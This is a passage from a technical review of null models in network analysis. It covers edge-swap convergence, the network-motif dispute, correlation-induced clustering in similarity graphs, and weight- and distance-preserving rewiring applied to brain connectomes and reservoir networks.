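A swap changes only two edges, so the early graphs in the process still resemble the original. Mathematicians have proved limits on how many swaps the resemblance can last, but only for certain kinds of graph, and these limits are too high to be useful in practice. For 1,000 nodes with ten edges each, one formula that Dutta and colleagues quote gives about 10⁴⁴ swaps, before multiplying by an unstated constant.

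In practice, far fewer swaps are enough. Milo and colleagues found that the number of feed-forward loops in the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli* levelled off after about one swap per edge, and they considered 100 swaps per edge more than adequate for many networks. Dutta and colleagues ran a formal test on 509 real and partly artificial networks, and it typically detected convergence after about 20 swaps per edge. The figures of 1 and 20 are compatible, since a statistical test needs extra steps to confirm that a measure has stopped drifting. Running too many swaps only takes extra computer time, so it is safer than stopping early and getting the wrong random graphs.

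The test tracks *degree assortativity*, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Updating it after each swap requires the degrees of only four nodes, so it takes much less computation to track than path length. Dutta and colleagues found that clustering, path length and the number of triangles had generally settled by the time assortativity did. If all nodes have the same degree, assortativity is undefined and the researcher must track another measure. The choice of statistical test also matters, because the Raftery–Lewis diagnostic, a standard method, indicated convergence too early for more than 90% of the networks.

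Once the process has converged, the researcher can save a graph, attempt about two more swaps per edge, and save the next. Dutta and colleagues recommend this spacing for graphs with a density below 0.134. In denser graphs, the spacing has to be worked out for each graph because too many attempts fail by duplicating an existing edge. The share that fails this way is roughly 2ρ − ρ², where ρ is the density. For Huang and colleagues' attention-head graphs, which have a density of 25%, that is 44% of attempts.

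A simpler check is to measure how many edges have moved. Each successful swap moves two of a graph's M edges. After S successful swaps, the chance that a given edge has never moved is (1 − 2/M)^S, which is close to e^(−2S/M).

| Successful swaps per edge | Edges never moved |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | less than 0.01% |

The researcher can also compare the original and rewired edge lists directly. The overlap will not fall to zero, because some original edges reappear by chance. In a graph with a quarter of all possible edges, about a quarter of the original ones will be present even after perfect randomisation. It is therefore more useful to check whether the overlap has stopped falling. In a network of 2,742 edges, Dutta and colleagues found that assortativity was still moving away from its original value after 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 swaps per edge.

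### The dispute over network motifs

Even perfectly sampled random graphs can support a wrong conclusion if the null model needs to preserve more than degrees. This was at issue in a 2004 dispute in *Science*. *Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002), published earlier in the same journal, had looked for *motifs*, patterns of a few nodes that are more common in a real network than in random graphs with the same degrees. It found several in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, including the feed-forward loop. Many researchers took such an excess as evidence that evolution had favoured the pattern for its function.

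*Comment on "Network Motifs"* (Artzy-Randrup et al., 2004) objects that neurons close together are more likely to connect than distant ones. Two neurons that both connect to a third are probably near each other, so they will often be connected too. Swapping edges ignores position and so destroys this effect.

To demonstrate the problem, they placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, making nearby nodes more likely to be connected. No rule favoured any motif. They then compared this network with 2,000 rewired versions and found that the feed-forward loop and two other motifs reported in the worm were all significantly over-represented, with z-scores above 2.

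They found a similar problem in networks that grow by *preferential attachment*, in which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many edges. Feed-forward loops were too common when all edges pointed from older nodes to newer ones, and too rare when the directions were random. Neither network had undergone selection, yet the usual interpretation would be that evolution had selected for the loop in the first and against it in the second.

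Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue (*Response to comment on "network motifs"*, 2004). Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, then derived how often every pattern of three or four nodes should occur when the probability of an edge falls with distance (*Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*). They concluded that distance alone does not account for the motifs in many real networks, including neuronal ones.

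Neither side established where the worm's motifs came from. The grid network proves that distance can produce an excess of motifs without selection. Artzy-Randrup et al. went further and called local wiring the more likely source of the worm's motifs, although they had not tried to model the worm realistically. Itzkovitz and Alon's result counts against distance as the whole explanation, but other constraints, such as which types of cell can connect, could still produce motifs without selection for their function. In trained networks too, showing that training favoured a pattern because it is useful takes other evidence, such as the effect of disabling it.

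### A fly connectome against three controls

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, by Nalin Dhiman, shows both the value of a degree-preserving null model and the need to check it. Dhiman tested whether an artificial network learns faster when its wiring copies the fly's visual system. The connectome had 45,669 nodes and 1,513,231 directed edges, of which 12,380 were self-loops. The network had to report the direction in which a visual edge moved across its field of view. Dhiman compared the connectome with control graphs after five and ten training steps, using three random seeds.

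In the original comparison, the control matched the connectome's numbers of nodes, edges and self-loops but not its degrees. Both networks also started from a checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) trained on the connectome. Dhiman then corrected these two weaknesses one at a time. The table gives the control's value minus the connectome's after five steps, so a positive gap means the connectome had lower loss or activity.

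| Starting parameters | Control graph | Loss gap | Activity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome checkpoint | Same counts | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Shared random start | Same counts | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Shared random start | Same degrees | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

The loss gap disappeared when both networks had the same random initialization, even though the control graph's degrees still differed from the connectome's. The connectome's apparent advantage in learning therefore came from parameters already adapted to its wiring. Its degrees do not explain the advantage, even though the gap is also close to zero in the degree-preserving comparison.

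However, equal losses after so little training are weak evidence that wiring makes no difference. The task had six evenly spaced directions, which the network output as two numbers, a cosine and a sine. If the loss is averaged over the two, as in most software, a network that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5. After five steps from a random start, the loss was 0.516 for the connectome and 0.517 for the rewired graphs, so they may have learned almost nothing. The paper's own formula adds the two errors instead of averaging them, which would raise the loss for outputting zero to 1 and make it less likely that the networks had learned so little.

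Most of the activity gap also came from the checkpoint, since the shared random start reduced it by 97%, from 1.206 to 0.032. Dhiman says the remaining 0.032, about 6% of the connectome's activity, disappeared because of the degree-preserving null model. This conclusion depends on how thoroughly the swaps randomised the graph.

Dhiman made 250,000 successful swaps for each rewired graph and left the self-loops in place. That is 0.17 swaps per edge for the other 1,500,851 edges, so about 72% of them probably never moved. Dhiman acknowledges that some edges never moved but does not say how many. The process needed about six times as many swaps according to Milo and colleagues' results, and about 120 times as many according to Dutta and colleagues' results, although Dutta and colleagues studied undirected graphs. Counting only successful swaps also biases the algorithm, but 99.2% of attempts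 succeeded, so this should matter little.

The rewired graphs kept most of the connectome's edges, so their activity would probably have been similar to the connectome's whether or not degrees explain it. Dhiman repeated the comparison with five rewired graphs and got nearly the same result, an average activity gap of −0.011. The repetition adds less evidence than it seems to, because any two of the five graphs probably share at least half their edges.

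The results give Dhiman's explanation some support. If the detailed wiring had caused the gap of 0.032, and the effect grew in proportion to the edges moved, moving 28% of them should have produced a gap of about 0.009. The observed gap was slightly negative. But the standard deviations of activity between runs, 0.015 to 0.019, were larger than this difference, and we have no reason to expect the effect to be proportional.

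A more thorough test would take little compute. Twenty swaps per edge is about 30 million swaps for this connectome. Dutta and colleagues generated 1,000 random versions of a 3,303-edge network in about 30 seconds on a laptop, and that required at least 6.6 million attempted swaps. At that speed, each properly rewired connectome would take two or three minutes to generate.

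## Why similarity graphs need a different null

Edge swapping assumes that edges can be rearranged freely as long as each node keeps its degree. The edges of a similarity graph can't be rearranged as freely, because correlations constrain one another. If two brain regions both closely follow a third, they must also correlate with each other. Thresholding a correlation matrix therefore tends to produce triangles whatever system the data came from, and swapping edges breaks up those triangles. As a result, almost any similarity graph looks like a small world compared with its rewired versions, whether its nodes are brain regions or attention heads.

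### How two correlations limit a third

Write r₁₂ for the correlation between signals 1 and 2, and so on. The *partial correlation* between signals 1 and 3 is the correlation that remains after removing whatever signal 2 predicts in each. Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks*, give it as

(r₁₃ − r₁₂r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

Like any correlation, this cannot fall below −1. Solving for r₁₃ gives a lower bound:

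r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

If r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.9, r₁₃ must be at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A graph with an edge for every correlation above 0.6 will therefore always include the third edge of the triangle.

Weaker correlations guarantee much less.

| Correlation of signals 1 and 3 with signal 2 | Lowest possible r₁₃ | r₁₃ if the partial correlation is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
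| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column is the product r₁₂r₂₃, the correlation that signals 1 and 3 have only because both resemble signal 2. When r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.5, the bound is useless, but the resulting correlation of 0.25 still makes the pair more likely than an unrelated pair to pass a threshold. This tendency probably matters more in practice than the strict bound. *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) found that the correlations between neighbours are much higher than the bound requires, according to a later summary in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*.

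Negative correlations have the opposite effect. Two signals that each have a correlation of −0.9 with a third must have a correlation of at least +0.62 with each other, so a graph of strong negative correlations will have few triangles. A 2026 study of the mouse motor cortex, *Deriving functional network topology from in vivo two-photon calcium imaging*, computed the small-world index against degree-preserving random graphs. Under anaesthesia the index was 3.18 for graphs of positive correlations and 0.56 for graphs of negative ones. Correlation alone would push both values in these directions, so neither is good evidence about how the cortex is organised.

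The rewired baseline is also unsuitable for graphs built from partial correlations, which hold all the other signals constant. Zalesky and colleagues found that these graphs are inherently less clustered than random ones, whereas graphs built from full correlations are inherently more clustered. For example, no valid correlation matrix allows three signals to all have partial correlations of 0.5 or more with one another, so a graph thresholded at 0.5 can never contain a triangle. Such a graph would look unusually unclustered compared with rewired graphs.

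### Small worlds from noise

Even unrelated signals can produce a small-world graph if the recordings are short. In an extreme case, each random series has only three time points. Subtracting the mean leaves each series with two degrees of freedom, so its correlations with the other series depend only on its direction in a plane. We can therefore place each series on a circle, where nearby points are strongly correlated. If the noise is normally distributed, the points are spread evenly around the circle.

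Suppose a researcher connects the 10% of pairs with the highest correlations. Each node is then linked to the nodes within 18 degrees on either side. Two random nodes in that 36-degree arc are within 18 degrees of each other three-quarters of the time, so the clustering coefficient is about 0.75. An Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density has a coefficient of 0.10.

The effect is weaker for longer series because they have more directions in which to differ. In *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks*, Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011) simulated independent series of various lengths to measure how much of the effect remains. At a density of about 10%, clustering could be more than twice the Erdős–Rényi value, while paths were at most about 1.2 times as long. Many studies would classify such a graph as a small world. The excess clustering did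 not depend on the number of nodes, so recording from more places would not remove it.

Slow signals behave like short ones, because successive values are nearly the same and add little information. Bialonski and colleagues made slow signals by replacing each value with an average over M neighbouring points. This divides the effective length of the series by about 2M/3 + 1/(3M). With M = 15, a series of 500 points carries about as much information as 50 independent points.

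Slowness also changed the nodes' degrees. Nodes whose signals happened to contain more low-frequency power tended to have more edges, while some other nodes lost all of theirs. A node could therefore become a hub just because its signal changes slowly, and degree-preserving rewiring would keep that hub in every random graph.

### Small worlds from random coupling

Longer recordings solve only part of the problem, because signals can be correlated without interacting directly. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, simulated linear systems in which each unit's next value depends on its own current value, the current values of the units coupled to it, and noise. They chose the couplings at random, as in an Erdős–Rényi graph, so the wiring was not small-world.

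In one example, they coupled 10% of the pairs among 100 units, simulated 300 time steps, and kept the strongest 10% of correlations as edges.

| | Coupling graph | Correlation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| Average path length | 2.16 | 2.31 |

The correlation graph had a small-world index of 2.04, with the coupling graph as the random baseline. Some of this could be noise from the short series, so in their main analysis Hlinka and colleagues calculated the exact correlations that an infinitely long recording would give. They varied system size, coupling strength and both densities, with 20 random systems for each combination. For the great majority of combinations, the index was above 1 in all 20 systems. It reached the hundreds for some sparse graphs, but its maximum among connected graphs was about 10.

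Their formula for the exact correlations shows where the triangles come from. Suppose coupling is weak and each unit depends on its own past as strongly as on one coupled neighbour. The correlation between two units is then roughly proportional to the number of neighbours they share, plus two if they are directly coupled. Units coupled to unit A share at least that neighbour, so they tend to correlate with one another as well as with A.

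The effect was weakest when the correlation graph had the same density as the coupling, since the threshold then kept mostly direct links. With sparse coupling, the index could fall close to 1. But researchers seldom know the density of the underlying coupling, and if some couplings are much weaker than others, indirect correlations can be stronger than direct ones. Using degree-preserving random graphs as the baseline lowered the index but did not remove the effect.

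A simulation cannot show how much of a real result has this cause. Hlinka, Hartman and colleagues tested that in *Small-world property of functional connectivity revisited*, using resting-state scans of 84 healthy volunteers. They divided the brain into 90 regions and kept 20% of the possible edges. They also fitted a linear model to the scans and simulated new data from it, first with the fitted coupling coefficients and then with those coefficients randomly rearranged. The average small-world index was 2.33 for the real scans, 2.32 for the fitted model and 2.18 for the model with rearranged coefficients.

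Random coupling thus reproduced 89% of the amount by which the real index exceeds 1. The rest was small but statistically significant. The result also held when the brain was divided into 200 regions, but only partly for other measures of dependence, such as mutual information. The fitted model is imprecise, because it has 8,100 coupling coefficients and each scan has only 240 time points. Errors in the coefficients may make the simulated coupling stronger than the brain's.

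### Small worlds from sensor spacing

Sensors can also be correlated because they record the same source. In *Inferring complex networks from time series of dynamical systems*, Bialonski (2012) analysed a magnetoencephalography recording, which measured the magnetic field of one healthy person's brain with 130 sensors around the head while the person's eyes were closed. Bialonski kept the strongest correlations as edges, so that each sensor had 15 edges on average. The graph's clustering coefficient was 0.58, which was 4.21 times the average of 100 rewired graphs, and its paths were 1.53 times as long as theirs. The graph is a small world by the criterion that Bialonski took from common practice (a clustering ratio above 2 and a path ratio below 2).

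Bialonski then built a second graph from the sensor positions alone, connecting the sensors that were closest together. Its clustering was 0.57, or 4.97 times the rewired baseline, and its path ratio was 1.55. The brain recording may still contain real organisation, but a high small-world index is not evidence of it when the sensor layout produces an even higher clustering ratio.

### Randomising the data instead of the graph

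A better null model for a similarity graph randomises the data or the correlation matrix, then applies the threshold rule used for the observed graph. Every random graph then comes from correlations that could occur together. Researchers use several such procedures, which differ in the properties they preserve.

| Procedure | Keeps | Randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent surrogates | Each signal's length and frequency content | All relations between signals |
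| Covariance-matched matrices | The average variance, and the mean and spread of the covariances | Which nodes are correlated, and each node's strength |
| Strength-preserving matrices | Each node's variance and summed correlations, on average | How each node's total is divided among the others |
| Linear model with random coupling | The fitted coupling coefficients | Which units they connect |

The usual way to make independent surrogates is to take the Fourier transform of each signal, keep the power at each frequency, randomise the phases (where each wave starts), and transform the result back. Doing this separately for every signal destroys the correlations between signals, but each one still varies as slowly as before. Shuffling the time points would also destroy this slowness, giving a baseline with too little clustering. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues,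 2023) describes another method, which joins the ends of each series into a ring and rotates the rings by random amounts.

Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz applied surrogates to brain recordings of 100 epileptic seizures. They divided each recording into 2.5-second windows and kept 10% of the possible edges. In the seizure they present in detail, clustering clearly differed from the surrogate level during the seizure, but less so before and after. The surrogate level also fell during the seizure and rose before its end, in line with the amount of low-frequency power. An Erdős–Rényi baseline would have stayed at about 0.1 throughout, so these changes in frequency would have looked like changes in organisation.

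Surrogates remove the effect of interest if that effect is the change in frequency content, but they remove too little for most claims about topology. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš point out that rejecting this null shows only that the signals are related in some way. Given enough data, the null would also be rejected for a randomly coupled system or for a set of sensors that pick up the same sources.

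**Covariance-matched matrices.** The Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer algorithm reduces the observed covariance matrix to three numbers: the average variance, the average covariance between different nodes, and the spread of those covariances. It then generates random data that match the three numbers on average. For a correlation matrix, where every variance is 1, the number of random values per node is

(1 − mean²) / spread²,

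rounded down, with a minimum of 2. The mean and the spread (standard deviation) are those of the correlations between different nodes.

Suppose the real system has two equal modules, with correlations of 0.5 within each and 0 between them. In a large system about half the pairs fall within a module, so the mean and standard deviation of the correlations are both about 0.25, and the algorithm generates 15 values per node. Such short random series produce a lot of clustering by chance. The baseline is high partly because the real modules made the correlations vary so much, so comparing the real system with it may understate the structure the researcher wants to detect.

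**Strength-preserving matrices.** The Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer algorithm treats all nodes alike, so it does not reproduce hubs. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (Masuda, Kojaku and Sano, 2018) instead fits a normal distribution that preserves each node's expected variance and strength but is otherwise as random as possible. The paper tests this model on a questionnaire about motivation at school, brain scans of two people, and Japanese and US share prices. In all five datasets, weighted clustering was higher than for white noise but lower than for the strength-preserving model, so the same data count as more or less clustered than expected depending on the null model.

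This null model cannot support a claim that some nodes are unusually strong, because it preserves node strengths. The fitting procedure also often fails when there are fewer samples than nodes. Avoiding this for a graph of 5,120 neurons, such as the one Zheng and colleagues built for a language model, means recording activity on more than 5,120 tokens.

**Linear models with random coupling.** Hlinka and colleagues used this method for the 84 brain scans. It comes closest to testing whether the pattern of interactions matters, because the random systems still contain interactions and the indirect correlations they cause. It removes the effect of interest if the researcher is studying those indirect correlations, for example when asking which regions are active together for any reason. It also needs a time series long enough for a reliable fit and a system that a linear model describes reasonably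 well.

Another approach is to correct the measure. Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues define a clustering coefficient that replaces the correlation between two neighbours of a node with their partial correlation, given that node. If both neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 with the node and 0.81 with each other, they contribute nothing, because the indirect path alone would produce a correlation of 0.81. The measure needs no threshold. But it uses the absolute value of the partial correlation, so a pair that is much less correlated than expected also counts as clustered. If the two neighbours had a correlation of 0.62, the lowest possible given their correlations with the node, they would contribute the maximum. The measure therefore still needs a null model.

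### Three null models on the same patients

Hosseini and Kesler measured grey matter volume in 90 brain regions in 28 leukaemia survivors and 31 healthy controls. They correlated the volumes of each pair of regions across the people in each group, so each group had a single graph. Because there was no time series, they could not use phase-randomised surrogates or linear models of change over time. They instead compared rewired graphs, covariance-matched matrices, and data in which they had shuffled each person's regional volumes as null models. They used graph densities from 22% to 50%.

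| Null model | Clustering, p-value for group difference | Small-world index, p-value for group difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired graphs | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Covariance-matched matrices | 0.151 | 0.076 |
| Shuffled data | 0.371 | 0.247 |
| None (raw clustering) | 0.164 | |

Controls had higher values in every row, but the difference in clustering was significant only with rewired graphs. The raw difference was not significant, so dividing by the rewired baseline produced the significant result. Across resampled versions of both groups' graphs, those with degrees skewed towards a few high values had more clustering after rewiring (r = 0.41). The formula for the clustering that degrees produce predicts this pattern, since uneven degrees raise ⟨k²⟩, although Hosseini and Kesler call the mechanism unclear.

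There is only weak evidence that the null model changed the direction of a group difference. At densities between 30% and 46%, survivors had longer relative paths than controls under the covariance-matched and shuffled-data null models, but shorter ones under the rewired-graph null model. None of these differences was close to significant (p-values from 0.28 to 0.49), so their directions could easily be due to chance.

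None of the three null models was fully satisfactory. Rewiring ignores the constraints on correlations. The covariance-matched graphs did not match the observed degrees, which made them less suitable for judging path length. Shuffling the data changed the distribution of correlations. Both groups had a small-world index above 1 with every null model, but the index was below 1.2 with the covariance-matched graphs.

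### When correlation is the finding

The clustering that correlation produces reflects real similarity in the data. If the activity of five brain regions rises and falls together, the ten edges among them are correct, even if a single outside input drives all five. A researcher who wants to know which units behave alike can report that group without showing that it is more clustered than a random correlation matrix. Zalesky and colleagues therefore conclude that correlation "can and should be used" to measure connectivity, with suitable null models for the network measures.

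A null model is essential for stronger claims, such as that the clustering is unusually high or that it reveals how the units are wired. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš criticize only such inferences from correlations and do not dispute small-world findings based on the brain's physical connections.

A suitable null model can also reveal groups that a standard one misses. *Introduction to correlation networks* describes a study by Almog and colleagues of the mouse brain's biological clock, a small region whose neurons follow a common daily rhythm. Ordinary modularity failed to find groups that were positively correlated inside and negatively correlated with each other. The researchers therefore used a null model from random matrix theory, which splits the correlation matrix into patterns of joint variation, each with a size called its eigenvalue. For N independent signals of length T, the largest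 eigenvalue should be about (1 + √(N/T))², which is 2.25 for 100 signals of 400 points. Patterns with eigenvalues below roughly this limit could be noise, and the pattern with the largest eigenvalue is usually the common rhythm.

The null model kept both the noise and the common rhythm, so only the correlations specific to groups of neurons stood out. There were two such groups, one in the inner part of the region and one in the outer part, each symmetric between left and right. Their relative size and the strength of their interaction varied with day length. The analysis used neither position nor day length to find the groups, so these patterns are independent evidence that the groups are real.

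## Keeping weights, distance and architecture fixed

Physical connections do not constrain one another the way correlations do, so edge swapping is a reasonable starting point for a connectome or a graph of trained weights. But it changes node strengths, connection lengths and, in a layered network, which layers connect. Any of these changes could create a difference that a researcher then attributes to topology.

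Suppose edge A–B has a weight of 10 and edge C–D a weight of 1, and a swap replaces them with A–D and C–B. If the weight of 10 moves to A–D and the weight of 1 to C–B, D's strength rises by 9 and B's falls by 9, although all four nodes keep their degrees. In a directed graph, keeping each weight with its source node preserves every node's out-strength but not its in-strength.

In *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) made 10,000 rewired versions of one of their maps of human nerve-fibre pathways, in which about 2% of regions were hubs with exceptional strength. Only 0.03% of the rewired versions had a strength distribution with a similarly long tail. A comparison with these graphs cannot show whether some other feature of the brain is a by-product of its strong hubs, because they hardly ever have strong hubs themselves.

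### Matching node strengths

Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, introduced a null model that keeps degrees and the full set of weights exactly, and node strengths approximately. It works as follows:

1. Rewire the graph by swapping edges, and remove all the weights.
2. Rank the original weights by size.
3. Work out how much strength each node still needs. For each edge without a weight, multiply the needs of its two nodes, and rank the edges by this product.
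4. Pick one of these edges at random and give it the original weight of the same rank.
5. Take that edge and that weight off the lists, and repeat from step 3 until every edge has a weight.

Repeating step 3 keeps errors from building up. If a node receives a large weight early, less of its strength is left to assign, so its other edges move down the ranking. In artificial networks of at least 100 nodes, node strengths in the null model correlated with the original strengths at above 0.9. In 18 brain networks of 112 regions, the average correlation was 0.993 for positive weights and 0.996 for negative weights, which the procedure handles separately.

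The edges in those brain networks were correlations, and rearranging their weights has the same flaw as swapping edges. The procedure therefore suits physical connections better than the data Rubinov and Sporns designed it for.

Milisav and colleagues match strengths by *simulated annealing*, a general optimisation method. Their algorithm starts from a rewired graph whose edges already have weights, and repeatedly proposes exchanging the weights of two random edges. The error is the mean squared difference between the nodes' current and original strengths. The algorithm always accepts an exchange that lowers the error. It accepts one that raises the error by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the algorithm runs. Accepting some bad exchanges early on prevents the algorithm from getting stuck in an arrangement that no single exchange can improve.

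With annealing, the rank correlation between original and null strengths averaged between 0.996 and almost 1 across four brain maps, higher than with the procedure of Rubinov and Sporns on all four. That procedure gave higher correlations than plain swapping, but it reproduced the overall distribution of strengths less well in three of the maps. Annealing is less accurate for very sparse networks and for those with extremely uneven degrees or weights.

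Preserving more in a null model usually makes a finding look less surprising, but Milisav and colleagues found an exception. A *weighted rich club* is a group of high-degree nodes whose connections to one another are stronger than a baseline predicts. In one of their two datasets, the rich club was significant only against the annealed graphs. It was not significant in either dataset against graphs from Rubinov and Sporns's procedure. This is likely because high-degree brain regions have many weak long-range connections, so their strengths are lower than their degrees suggest. Plain swapping gives these regions too much strength, which raises the baseline and hides the rich club.

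Matching node strengths as well as degrees can also make a network's observed modularity look more exceptional. In 36 of 37 networks, most of them social, the random graphs had lower modularity when they matched both than when they matched degrees alone.

### Separating wiring from weight placement

Even a null model that matches strengths changes both which nodes connect and which edge carries which weight. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, measured the two effects separately in connectomes used as *reservoirs*. A reservoir is a recurrent network (its nodes feed back into one another) whose connections never change. Only a simple output layer learns the task, so any difference in performance between two reservoirs must come from their fixed connections. Earlier studies had found that human connectomes can outperform their rewired versions, which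 suggests that the brain's wiring is special.

Write s for the connectome's score on the task, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the rewired graphs. The usual result is the z-score (s − μ)/σ. Now take the connectome's own wiring, reassign its weights by the same rule that the null model uses, and call the average score s̄. Adding and subtracting s̄ in the numerator gives

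(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ.

The first term on the right measures the effect of wiring by comparing real wiring with random wiring under the same weight rule. The second measures the effect of weight placement by comparing the real weights with reassigned weights on the same wiring. If the second term isn't zero, the usual z-score does not measure wiring alone.

The value of s̄ has to be an average over many random assignments. A single assignment adds noise of about one unit of z, as large as some of the effects being measured. With only one assignment per brain, the average wiring effect in a group of five adults could have come out anywhere from 0.01 to 2.07.

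Bertamini and colleagues applied the identity to 200 adult connectomes of 83 regions each. The task was to reproduce the output of a nonlinear system with a memory of ten steps. They used three null models, each of which rewires the connectome by swapping edges and then places the original weights by a different rule.

| Weight rule | Usual z-score | Wiring term | Share due to weight placement |
|---|---|---|---|
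| Random shuffle (keeps degrees only) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 28% |
| Simulated annealing | about 3.0 | 1.31 | 56% |
| Rank matching | about 10.5 | 2.63 | 75% |

A wiring effect remains under all three rules. With the random shuffle, it was significant in 157 of the 200 brains, whereas the usual z-score, although larger, was significant in only 25. The wiring test can detect smaller effects because it uses many scores for each brain instead of one.

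The rank-matching row shows how a faulty null model can inflate a result. This rule, which recent reservoir studies have used as a strict control, is a shortcut. It ranks the edges only once, by the product of their nodes' original strengths, so it puts the largest weights between hubs. Researchers rescale each reservoir so that its largest eigenvalue, which governs whether activity grows or fades, has a set value. Heavy links between hubs raise that eigenvalue, so rescaling shrinks all the weights. The random networks then respond too weakly and perform badly for a reason unrelated to their topology.

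In five adults, the shortcut reproduced node strengths with a correlation of only 0.88, while the full procedure of Rubinov and Sporns reached 0.99. The usual z-score was 11.68 with the shortcut and 3.42 with the full procedure. Weight placement accounted for 96% of the 3.42, though these five brains were not typical of the 200.

The percentages in the table also depend on the reservoir's settings. When Bertamini and colleagues varied the target eigenvalue in 20 adults, the share due to weight placement ranged from 5% to 33% with the random shuffle and from 3% to 91% with annealing. At the lowest target eigenvalue, weight placement hid a wiring effect, so the usual z-score was 0.02 even though the wiring term was 0.27. On a test of linear memory, five adult connectomes seemed to do much worse than their shuffled versions (z = −2.76), but the wiring term was slightly positive (0.30).

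### Newborn brains and a matched artificial graph

Bertamini and colleagues then analysed 524 newborns, born after 23 to 42 weeks of gestation. The average wiring term was 2.28 with the random shuffle and 4.93 with annealing. These values are higher than in adults, but the adult and newborn graphs were made with different brain atlases and processing methods, so the difference is weak evidence about development. The results also do not describe wiring before experience, because all the infants were scanned at least 37 weeks after the mother's last period, when those born early had already spent weeks outside the womb.

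The wiring term barely changed with gestational age, and the direction of the change depended on the null model. Under the random shuffle, it fell slightly with age (r = −0.139, p = 0.001). Under annealing, it rose slightly, which was significant by rank correlation (0.118, p = 0.007) but not by ordinary correlation (0.044, p = 0.31).

The disagreement came from the denominator of the z-score, because the annealed graphs' scores varied less for infants born later. Suppose a connectome scores 0.010 higher than the average of its random graphs at every age, but the standard deviation of the random graphs' scores falls from 0.0050 to 0.0045. The z-score then rises from 2.0 to 2.2, although the difference in scores is the same. When Bertamini and colleagues used the raw difference, both null models gave a slight decline with age (r = −0.138 and −0.119). Age explained under 2% of the variance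 in both cases.

Reassigning weights on a newborn's unchanged wiring made the score vary 1.14 times as much as it varied across the randomly shuffled graphs. Even the wiring term therefore divides a difference in wiring by a spread that comes mostly from weights, which is another reason to report the raw difference as well.

The newborn result also depends on an output layer with almost no penalty on large coefficients. In five infants born at term, raising the penalty from 0.000001 to 0.0001 brought the wiring term below 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, when the weight rule was a random shuffle. The result weakened less in the annealed comparison.

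To find out whether the advantage is particular to brains, Bertamini and colleagues tested artificial graphs with the same number of nodes and edges, the same weights and nearly the same strengths. One type was the *Watts–Strogatz graph*, made by linking each node in a ring to its near neighbours and then moving some of the edges at random. Moving a few edges shortens the paths but keeps most of the clustering, which makes the graph a small world.

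The Watts–Strogatz graphs did at least as well as the newborn connectomes. Their wiring term was 0.89 higher with the random shuffle (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.27) and about equal with annealing (−0.16, from −0.57 to 0.25). A newborn's wiring helps a reservoir, but a generic small-world graph helps as much. The size of the 0.89 margin means little, because the artificial graphs had much more even degrees than the brains, and across the 524 infants, connectomes with more even degrees tended to have a larger wiring term. The comparison also used only five newborn connectomes as templates.

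Moving more edges at random eventually removed the advantage. The wiring term averaged 3.18 for graphs with a small-world index above 1.9 and 0.08 for those below 1.3. Part of this drop is expected by construction, since a fully randomised Watts–Strogatz graph is nearly the same as its own rewired versions. The more informative result is that the advantage was still at full size with 10% of the edges moved and had vanished by 50%.

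### Connections that brains cannot afford

Swapping edges also ignores where nodes are, as the dispute over network motifs showed. Suppose brain regions A and B are 1 cm apart, C and D are 1 cm apart, and the two pairs are 10 cm from each other. The edges A–B and C–D have a total length of 2 cm. Swapping them for A–D and C–B increases the total to about 20 cm. Most pairs of regions are far apart, so random swaps tend to lengthen connections.

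Long connections take space and energy, and brains have few of them. Betzel and Bassett (2017), in *The specificity and robustness of long-distance connections in weighted, interareal connectomes*, examined five networks from flies, mice, macaques and humans. Nearby regions were almost always connected, many distant ones were not, and connections weakened with distance in all five. *The Wiring Economy Principle* reports that the human brain's total wiring is much shorter than that of almost any random network with the same degrees. Random rewiring therefore produces a network that could hardly exist as a brain, and features that result from short wiring alone will seem unusual in comparison.

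Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, changed the swap rule to prevent this. They accepted a swap only if no region's total connection length would exceed its total in the real cortex. The rule sets only an upper limit, but because random swaps increase connection lengths, the regions end up close to their original totals.

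They applied it to a map of 998 cortical regions with 17,865 connections. Plain swapping greatly weakened every feature they studied. The distance-preserving graphs kept most of these features, including much of the rich club and the cortex's hierarchy, in which high-degree regions link otherwise separate groups. The cortex was still more modular than these graphs and had a stronger core of tightly connected regions, so wiring length does not fully explain those two features.

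The distance rule also limits how random the graphs can be. Their overlap with the real cortex, on a scale from 0 (no shared edges) to 1 (identical graphs), was 0.05 after plain swapping and 0.49 with the distance rule. Some features may have survived because so many of the original edges did. This makes the features that the rule reproduced harder to interpret, but it strengthens the case for modularity and the core, which differed from the real cortex despite the overlap.

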